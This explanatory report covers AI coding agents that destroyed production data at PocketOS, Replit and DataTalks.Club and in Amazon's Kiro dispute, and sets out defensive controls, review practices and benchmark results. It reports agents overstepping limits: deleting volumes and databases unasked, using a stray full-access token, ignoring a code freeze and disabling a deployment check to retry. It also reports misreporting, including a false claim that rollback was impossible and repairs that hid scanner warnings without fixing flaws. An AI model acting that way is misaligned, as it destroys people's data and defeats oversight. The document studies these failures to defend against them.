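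### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud company, and used the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in staging, the agent found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

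To do this, the agent looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single deletion request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups that Railway listed with the volume were gone.

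The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it happened on Saturday, the day Crane published his post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has the date 27 April, probably the day the OECD created the entry.

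The OECD's AI-generated summary also mentions a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours is roughly how long Crane had waited for an answer when he wrote his post. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, so his customers could use the software again, but their recent reservations were missing. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, Railway recovered the missing data from emergency backups on Sunday evening. The recent data were therefore unavailable for about two days.

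The recovery took only 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive, both men told ABC News. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the case (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent used a token it found on the user's machine. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its website, but erased them immediately if they were deleted through its API, the interface for programs. This had already affected at least one other customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee explains the difference to that customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support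 forum.

Crane complains that customers couldn't restrict what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that they could restrict one to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Both seem to be partly right. Abdelwahab's options for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, and one restricted to staging would have protected production. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's web addresses, a token restricted to the production project would probably still have allowed the deletion.

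The written rules didn't prevent the deletion. One of them, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them, but the agent deleted the disk through a web request, so the rule didn't literally apply. Crane also points out that Cursor's documentation advertises protection against commands that could destroy production. Leib's report contains no response from Cursor, and it is unclear why that protection didn't stop the request.

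| Step | Protection that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a credential error by itself | An instruction to stop at any access error, although the agent could have ignored it |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping secrets out of every file the agent can read |
| The token worked on production | A token limited to staging, or to managing web addresses |
| Railway's API accepted the deletion | Deletion protection that the token couldn't switch off |
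| The volume disappeared at once | The 48-hour delay that Railway's website already had |
| The backups disappeared too | A copy in a separate account |

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and extended it to backups. The delay protects customers who still have overly powerful tokens in old files, as long as they notice the deletion in time.

### The Replit deletion

The agent that deleted a database in July 2025 already had access to it, so it didn't need to find a token. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent, which came from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. According to SaaStr, the app's development and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

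Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. After some of its queries returned no data, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. To enforce it, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to write to the database and publish code until Lemkin ended the freeze. SaaStr notes that Replit's product had no such control.

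The agent then said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying and trying to conceal the deletion. But SaaStr also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so the model may have generated a plausible answer without the relevant information. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statements. Anyone in his position should ask the provider what it can recover, since the agent may not have that information.

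Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss ideas without letting the agent change anything. The separation was still in beta, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

Under the current rules in Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. If a user removes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days. However, the agent can change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in it. A user who approves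 the changes without reading them can therefore lose production data.

### Why a confession isn't evidence of the cause

After each deletion, the victim asked the agent to explain what it had done. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Several news reports presented these replies as admissions.

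A model generates such a reply in the same way as any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. Here the conversation contains the rules, the destructive command and an angry question about why the agent broke the rules, so an apology that goes through the rules one by one is a likely continuation. The harness keeps the text of earlier steps, which may include some reasoning the model wrote before the command, but not the calculations inside the model that produced the command. A different model given the same conversation could write a similar confession to a deletion it did not carry out.

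Some statements in a confession can still be true. If the PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, an engineer could check this against the record of its tool calls. Its statement that it had guessed the volume belonged to staging is harder to verify, because it concerns why the agent acted. Another reason for caution is that the Replit agent that gave the story about panic also made a false claim about rollback. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises readers to be sceptical of details the chatbot supplied.

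The provider's audit log and the harness's record of commands are better sources. They can show which file the agent opened, which token it used and what that token allowed. This is enough to choose a fix, because a token that can delete production resources should be replaced regardless of why the model used it.

### Seven controls and what they cost

The technical remedies are based on least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs. Controls that limit what an agent can reach come first, followed by those that limit the harm if it reaches too much. The costs are rough estimates and vary by provider.

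| Control | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for production and staging | Changes need a separate release to production | A second system to pay for and keep similar to the first |
| Read-only access by default | A wait whenever a task needs a write | Deciding which tasks need more access |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Seconds to issue, or minutes if a person must approve | A service that issues them, and a set of permissions for each kind of task |
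| Secrets outside the agent's files | A fraction of a second per call | Moving old secrets and protecting the store |
| Deletion protection | A few minutes per planned deletion | Checking that new resources have it |
| Delayed deletion | Two to seven days before the space is free | Storage charges, and confusion about what still exists |
| Policy layer | A fraction of a second per call, and longer after a mistaken refusal | Updating the rules when the provider's interface changes |

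**Separate accounts.** An agent with credentials for only the staging account can't delete production, even if it confuses the two. Chandler describes a March 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted the production database of a course platform run by Alexey Grigorev of DataTalks.Club. Grigorev was using the agent to help build a new website on the same infrastructure, and it deleted the database while trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake. Amazon restored the data within 24 hours. If the new website had had its own account, a mistaken deletion there would not have affected the course platform.

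**Read-only access.** Most diagnosis and all inventory work require only read access. It is better to let the agent read from a replica, as Replit does. A replica is a continuously updated copy of the live database, and using it keeps heavy queries off the original, although the newest records take a moment to appear. The team should also exclude customers' personal details if the agent doesn't need them.

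**Short-lived credentials.** When an engineer asks an agent to restart the shop's worker, a separate service can issue a credential that works only for that worker and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent leaves the credential in a file, another agent that finds it a month later can't use it. However, a credential can expire halfway through a long task such as a migration, so the agent needs a way to renew it without gaining more access.

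Railway offers something similar through a server that uses MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

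**Secrets outside the agent's files.** The team can let the agent make authenticated requests without giving the model the credential. A small program that the agent can't access can receive each request, add the credential and forward it to the provider. The team should also search the files needed for the task for forgotten tokens, then run the agent in an isolated environment that contains only those files.

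Moving secrets to a provider's store also means that one break-in can expose many customers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October 2026. An intruder decrypted customer variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Short-lived credentials would limit the damage from such a theft, since many would expire before the thief could use them.

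**Deletion protection** makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until somebody switches the protection off. It works against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't change the setting. Grigorev added protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud after his accident. Protection that exists only in the Terraform files is weaker, because an agent that edits those files can remove it. Deletion protection can also block a legitimate change, for example when Terraform has to replace a database to change its configuration. An engineer should then find out why Terraform would destroy the database before switching the protection off.

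With **delayed deletion**, the provider accepts a deletion request but keeps the data for a fixed period. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab describes how Railway's program calculates a deletion time, marks the volume as scheduled and waits. The customer receives an email with a link that cancels the deletion.

The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before most engineers return to work. Replit's seven-day delay would cover the weekend. The notification should go to an address that someone reads on Saturdays and that the agent can't access.

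Complaints on Railway's forum show the disadvantages of a deletion grace period. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit, and there was no way to remove it early. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw a volume still on the list, assumed the deletion had failed and repeated it several times. An agent could make the same mistake and then try a broader command. The provider can prevent this by showing the volume's status as "scheduled for deletion" wherever a program can list it.

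A **policy layer** is a program between the agent and the provider that checks each call against fixed rules, like the one in Tian and colleagues' benchmark. It can enforce conditions that ordinary permissions often can't express, such as a limit of two restarts per hour or a ban on restarts during the nightly backup.

The rules should list the calls the agent may make and refuse all others. A list of forbidden calls is easier to start with, but it permits any call its author forgot to include. The PocketOS agent used an old deletion call that lacked the safeguards of Railway's newer ones, which is the sort of call such a list might omit. The agent must also have no other route to the provider. If it can find a token and send a web request directly, the call bypasses the policy layer.

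### Permissions for restarting one service

Suppose the shop wants an agent to restart the worker when confirmation emails are late. The restart is the only change the agent may make, but it needs to read enough to decide whether a restart makes sense.

| Call | Target | Allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read status and logs | Production worker | Yes | The system removes passwords and customer details from the logs |
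| Count messages | Production email queue | Yes | The agent sees the number of messages but not their contents |
| Restart | Production worker | Yes | At most twice an hour, and never during the backup |
| Restart | Web service, database or anything else | No | |
| Change a version, setting or memory limit | Anything | No | |
| Delete | Anything | No | |
| Read secrets, create credentials or change permissions | Anything | No | |
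| Any call not listed above | Anything | No | |

The ban on changing permissions is essential because an agent that can edit its own permissions can give itself any other permission. The limit of two restarts an hour prevents the agent from restarting a broken worker all night while the alert stays on.

A provider's permissions may not match the table exactly. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, the standard restart command works by editing the program's deployment record. Permission to edit that record also lets the agent install a different version or reduce the number of copies to zero. The team can instead give this permission to a small tool that only restarts the worker, and let the agent call that tool.

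Narrow permissions also reduce the number of faults an agent can repair. In the earlier example, the worker had run out of memory, and the agent restarted it with a higher limit. Under this table, the agent could only restart it with the old limit, and the worker might soon stop again. The agent would then have to report its findings and leave the memory limit to the on-call engineer, who might take ten minutes to respond. When the fault only delays emails, that short wait is worth accepting to keep the agent away from everything else.

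Before adopting the table, the team can estimate the effect on its own tasks by replaying past alerts in staging with broader permissions and recording every call the table would refuse. If many successful repairs needed more memory, the team could add a tool that raises the worker's limit up to a fixed maximum. If the refused calls were mostly attempts to read secrets or restart other services, the table's permissions should stay as they are.

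## Reviewing a change before it runs

Narrow permissions suit a job such as restarting a worker, but not maintaining the shop's Terraform files. Those files describe everything the company runs, and a legitimate edit may create, alter or destroy almost any of it. A team can let the agent edit the files freely if the team checks each change before it reaches production.

### One rename, from proposal to production

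Suppose the shop's Terraform files label the orders database `orders`, and an engineer asks an agent to change the label to `shop_orders` so that it matches the others. The label exists only in the files. The database's name at the cloud provider, "shop-orders", stays the same. The agent edits the label, updates every line that refers to it and opens a pull request, but the running system has not changed yet.

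Automatic checks come next. The command `terraform validate` confirms that the files are well formed and use settings that exist. A security scanner compares them with a list of risky settings, such as unencrypted disks. The rename passes both checks because the edited file still describes a valid database with no risky settings.

Terraform then produces a plan. To do so, it compares the files with the running resources and with its state record, a file that lists which real resource belongs to each label. The record links `orders` to the real database and contains nothing called `shop_orders`. Terraform therefore treats the old label as a database to remove and the new one as a database to build. In shortened form, the plan looks like this:

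```
# aws_db_instance.orders will be destroyed
# (because aws_db_instance.orders is not in configuration)
- resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    - identifier = "shop-orders" -> null
  }

# aws_db_instance.shop_orders will be created
+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop_orders" {
    + identifier = "shop-orders"
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Applying this plan would delete the live database and create an empty one. Creating the new one could also fail, because the name "shop-orders" stays in use until the deletion finishes. The edited lines in the pull request show only a tidier label, so someone who looks only at those lines would miss the deletion.

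The fix is to add a short `moved` block to the files, which records that both labels refer to the same database. The new plan ends with "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", and applying it only updates the state record.

Policy rules can catch the mistake if the agent leaves out that block. Terraform can export the plan in a machine-readable form that lists each resource's type and planned actions. The shop's rule might reject any plan that deletes a database or a storage volume, however harmless the edit looks, unless the database engineer has approved an exception. But this rule misses changes that do damage without deleting anything, such as opening the database to the internet, so the team needs a separate rule for each kind of harm.

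A person then reads the plan, starting with the totals and every resource that Terraform would destroy or replace. The reviewer can also consider whether the change is a good idea, which a rule can't check. The plan lists changes to resources but not their effects on customers. For example, doubling the database's memory appears as "1 to change", although the database may have to restart while customers are paying.

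The team should apply exactly the plan that the reviewer approved. Running `terraform apply` by itself calculates a new plan, which may differ if an engineer has changed something by hand since the review. The team can avoid this by saving the reviewed plan to a file and applying that file. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state record has changed since the plan was created.

A separate deployment program should hold the credentials for applying changes, because an agent that has them can skip the review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log, in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that turned the check off.

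### How often generated infrastructure code is right

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on stages much like these. The benchmark has 186 written requests for resources on Amazon's cloud. Each answer had to pass validation, produce a plan and satisfy rules that checked whether the plan contained what was requested. The middle column below is calculated from the paper's failure counts.

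| Model, first attempt | Valid | Valid, and produces a plan | Also does what was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 77.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 51.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.6% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

More than a quarter of GPT-5.4's valid answers failed a later stage. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), missing resources made up 28.6% of the errors where valid code didn't do what the user wanted, and outdated resources made up 23.8%.

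Tools and feedback help a great deal. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 41.4% to 70.4% when it could look up Terraform's documentation, and to 84.4% when it also got error messages and up to three more attempts. When Jouini added the text of the rules to the prompt, the rate reached 93.0%. Part of that last gain came from the rules describing the correct result for each task. A company's policy rules don't give away the answer this way, and it makes sense to show them to the agent before it writes anything.

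Jouini deployed none of the code, but *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested deployment in 153 scenarios for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. With up to 25 attempts and feedback, every model produced a deployable template in more than 90% of scenarios. However, only 25.2% of results matched the user's intent, and 8.4% passed the security checks. A cloud provider's error messages can help an agent write a template that deploys, but they don't show whether the template does what the user wanted.

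Editing an existing project is closer to everyday work than starting a new one. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) contains 100 editing tasks in AWS CDK, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of them in a single attempt. That model dates from early 2025, and even GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so all these success rates are probably lower than a current agent's would be.

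### What security scanners find

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, ran two scanners on code from seven models. Trivy looks for serious weaknesses, while Checkov also checks a long list of recommended practices. The results below are for valid code that the three large models wrote when given detailed instructions naming the scanners' checks.

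| Model | No serious finding in Trivy | No failed check in Checkov |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.4% | 1.4% |

When the prompt didn't mention security, code from these three models never passed Checkov and passed Trivy only 11 times in total. Security instructions therefore help, although GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed instructions than with general advice. The Checkov results overstate how dangerous the code is, because the two checks that failed most often require storage to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region. A garden shop storing product photos can reasonably do without either.

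Human-written files also fail these checks. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the same scanners on 634 templates written by people. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the models' code had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but the models still did worse when Shaw excluded those. The gap was widest in the smallest files. In files with 20 or more resources, the models' code had 1.4 times as many findings per resource, a difference that could have been due to chance. The human templates came from three public collections of reference and production-style infrastructure, which are probably tidier than most companies' files.

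An agent can send the scanner's warnings back to the model and ask for a repair, but a warning can disappear while the flaw remains. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) found that gemini-2.5-flash-lite removed the targeted warning in 83.3% of 96 repairs. The researchers could compare plans from before and after repair for only 14 of the real-world files, and they judged ten of those repairs deceptive, meaning that the repair removed the warning but not the flaw.

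That share comes from a small sample and is also doubtful. Nine of the deceptive cases in the paper concern a check that Alsaid and colleagues describe as a ban on overly broad permissions, but Vargas and colleagues list the same check number as a requirement for network logs. If Vargas and colleagues are right, some of these repairs may have done what the check demanded. Either way, the reviewer should confirm in the plan that the risky setting has changed.

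Code that developers submit for review may be better than raw model output. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub. They matched 2,645 pairs of pull requests, one by an agent and one by a person from the same project, and looked for signs of waste or poor organisation. Agents introduced such problems in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3%.

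Agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's, so reviewers have more to read. Maintainers also merged a smaller share of them. When an agent's involvement was disclosed, the merge rate was 8.4 percentage points lower than for people making the same kind of change in the same project. One of the most common problems in both agents' and people's pull requests was a state record kept outside shared storage. In February 2026, that problem helped destroy a live course platform.

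### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev used Terraform to manage the infrastructure for his course platform. Claude Code deleted that infrastructure on the night of 26 February, and Grigorev described the incident about a week later in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata.

Claude recommended a separate setup for Grigorev's new website, but he added the site to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. The events that followed took about an hour.

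1. At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let Claude run the plan and apply it. Without the state record, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build it again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked Claude to identify the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state record with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
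5. Claude reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup that way and would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the duplicates. This command deletes everything in the state record, which now listed the production platform.

The database, network and load balancers were gone, along with the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff restored the data from a copy he could not see. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

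Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Terraform's missing record explains the duplicates but not the deletion, because Terraform had the correct old record back by then. The mistake that caused the deletion was running a command that deletes everything in the record. Claude's explanation made sense for the record Terraform had started that evening, and Grigorev accepted it without seeing a list of what would be deleted.

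The first Terraform plan proposed to create a network and a database that already existed, which was reason enough not to apply it. Terraform can also produce a plan for a destroy command, and that plan would have listed the production database for deletion. According to Grigorev's timeline, though, the destroy command ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's request for confirmation. A policy rule against deleting databases would have rejected the destroy plan even if nobody had reviewed it, as long as Claude could not run Terraform without the rule.

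Grigorev says the incident was his own fault. He has moved the state record to shared storage, so a new computer uses the same record. Claude can still help prepare a change, but it may no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Nobody outside Amazon can reconstruct the December 2025 interruption at its cloud business in such detail. According to the Financial Times's sources, the AI coding tool Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had a human operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes.

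Amazon blames user error: a misconfigured role, which is a named set of permissions. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false.

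The two explanations of the December event are compatible. A role with too many permissions explains how Kiro could delete the environment, and the sources describe why it tried to. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro proposed the deletion. The disagreement is mostly about which to call the cause, and a team that uses agents has to deal with both.

Amazon did more than correct the role. It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access, the safeguard that the newspaper's sources said was missing. As The Stack points out, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The wording also leaves unclear whether the peer reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. Only a review of the change itself would let someone see a planned deletion before it runs.

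Separately, Fortune, again relaying the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. On 10 March, the executive in charge of the store's infrastructure used a regular weekly meeting to examine the causes. The peer-review rule came from the December incident in the cloud business, so it doesn't show what Amazon decided at this meeting.

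### Approval fatigue

Mandatory review helps only if reviewers pay attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that this is happening. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them (98%, if 2% were harmful). The figure also doesn't show how many approved commands did damage, or whether the 7% that users refused were dangerous or merely unhelpful.

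An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers would probably be more careful with their own production database.

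The same article reports that users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. These plans are descriptions of intended work, not Terraform plans, and people may reject them because they prefer another approach. But the difference suggests that people engage more with one meaningful proposal than with repeated requests to run commands. A Terraform plan similarly lets the reviewer consider the whole change at once.

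The case for automated screening is that a program doesn't tire. The checking model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't fall during long sessions. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their judgement to the automatic check would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were meant to be obvious. An earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A rule that rejects every plan containing a database deletion avoids this error because it doesn't depend on whether the user agreed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes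 to production themselves.

### How many harmful changes get through

Invented numbers show how rules and reviewers work together. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to the shop in a year, and 20 are harmful. Policy rules stop half of those, which leaves 10. Reviewers catch 60% of the remaining 10, so they stop six, and four get through:

20 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 4

Those four are only 0.4% of all changes but a fifth of the harmful ones, and one of them may be the change that deletes the orders. The next table varies both checks, using the testers' 13.6% as the lower figure for reviewers.

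| Rules stop | Reviewers catch, of the rest | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 13.6% | 3.5 |

Good rules with tired reviewers do slightly better here than mediocre rules with attentive reviewers. The team can also improve its rules permanently by adding one after each accident, while reviewers have to stay attentive every working day.

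The 60% must be the reviewers' catch rate on changes that the rules let through. A team that tested its reviewers on all 20 harmful changes might get too high a figure, because database deletions are easy for both rules and people to spot. If reviewers catch only 30% of the 10 subtler changes that remain, seven get through instead of four.

Reviewers also have to find those 10 harmful changes among 990 plans. Reading them all at five minutes each takes more than 82 hours, and about 99 of every 100 are harmless, which leads to approval fatigue. Suppose the rules automatically approve 800 routine changes, such as new labels, and one of them is harmful. Reviewers then have 190 plans to read, including nine harmful ones, and could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in about 48 hours. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 80%, they miss about 1.8 harmful changes. Including the one the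 rules approved, about 2.8 get through, fewer than when people read everything.

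## Repairing faults in a running system

A planned change can wait for a reviewer, but the company may lose orders until somebody repairs a fault in production. Suppose the garden shop's on-call agent receives four alerts within two minutes: orders are failing, pages are slow, the worker can't read the database, and a disk is 90% full. The agent has to do four things.

1. It groups the alerts. The failed orders, slow pages and stuck worker share a cause, while the full disk is a separate problem.
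2. It diagnoses the cause. Somebody has damaged an entry in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, so the shop's programs can't find the database.
3. It chooses an action. Restarting the web service wouldn't help, because the program would look up the same broken name again. The agent has to correct the DNS entry.
4. It carries out the repair and checks that a test order goes through.

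Agents can fail at any of these stages, but the hardest tests show them failing mostly at the last two.

### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live demonstration applications. Most involve a single fault, and the agent knows from the start that something is wrong. It submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and reports when it has finished. A model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the problem began rather than one it affected. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, these grades matched a human expert's in 95% of cases. A program checks the repair by examining the system itself.

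Each agent attempted every problem three times. Unlike Claude Code and Codex, Stratus is built specifically for reliability work.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
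| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Different agents had the highest diagnosis rate (72.6%) and the highest repair rate (78.5%), and no agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of its runs. For the last column, the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. Some saw evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

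Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89.2% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 61.5% of those it had diagnosed wrongly. It misdiagnosed 38.5% of all faults, so about 24 points of its 78.5% overall repair rate, or three repairs in ten, came after a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes a standard remedy works whatever the cause. In other cases, the agent noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else. It made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one.

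Repeated attempts are harmless in a test system, but at the shop each one would be another unreviewed change to production. The wrong explanation might also stay in the incident record, and a system such as FixItFlow could later turn it into a runbook.

All the agents did worse on unfamiliar faults. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the 34 problems that the researchers took from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of 13 problems with new kinds of failure. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 63.7% and 17.9%. In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk.

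Another problem was a retry storm. The application's programs gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. When a brief slowdown made requests time out, the retries created so much extra load that the system stayed slow after the original cause had gone. To explain this failure, an agent has to connect the retry settings with the limited computing capacity. Agents usually found the settings, and in one run Codex found the capacity limit, but no agent identified both.

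### About sixty faults in an hour

In production, faults can overlap, and the engineer starts with a stream of alerts instead of a description of the problem. Tian and colleagues designed SRE-Marathon to reproduce these conditions. Each run injects about 60 faults over an hour, at an increasing rate, then continues for half an hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once, and the peak is 10 or 11. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of the alerts could belong to more than one active fault.

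Every two minutes, the benchmark starts the agent with the full list of alerts and the agent's saved notes. It stops the agent after 110 seconds. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair after that earns no credit.

The score gives each fault three marks, each either 0 or 1. Mark *a* is 1 if the agent correctly linked at least one of the fault's alerts to an incident. Mark *b* is 1 if it named both the faulty service and what was wrong there, such as a particular setting. Mark *c* is 1 if its repair worked while the fault was still active. The value *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point in the run, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. For N faults:

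score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × sum of (a + ab + abc)/3

The multiplication means that a diagnosis counts only if the grouping was right, and a repair counts only if both were right. Suppose an agent faces 60 faults. It groups 40 correctly, also locates 20 of those, and also repairs 2 of those 20:

100 × (40 + 20 + 2) / (3 × 60) = 34.4

One attempted forbidden operation would halve this score to 17.2, even if the policy layer blocked it. None of the tested methods attempted one. An agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired nothing would still score 66.7.

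The researchers compared ten methods on three applications and ran nine of them with two models. The table shows selected results, averaged over the applications.

| Method | Model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
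| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

Runbook is a short program with a fixed table of responses. It rolls a service back when errors or delays increase, adds copies when the service is unavailable, and restarts it for most other alerts. Only Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 beat it.

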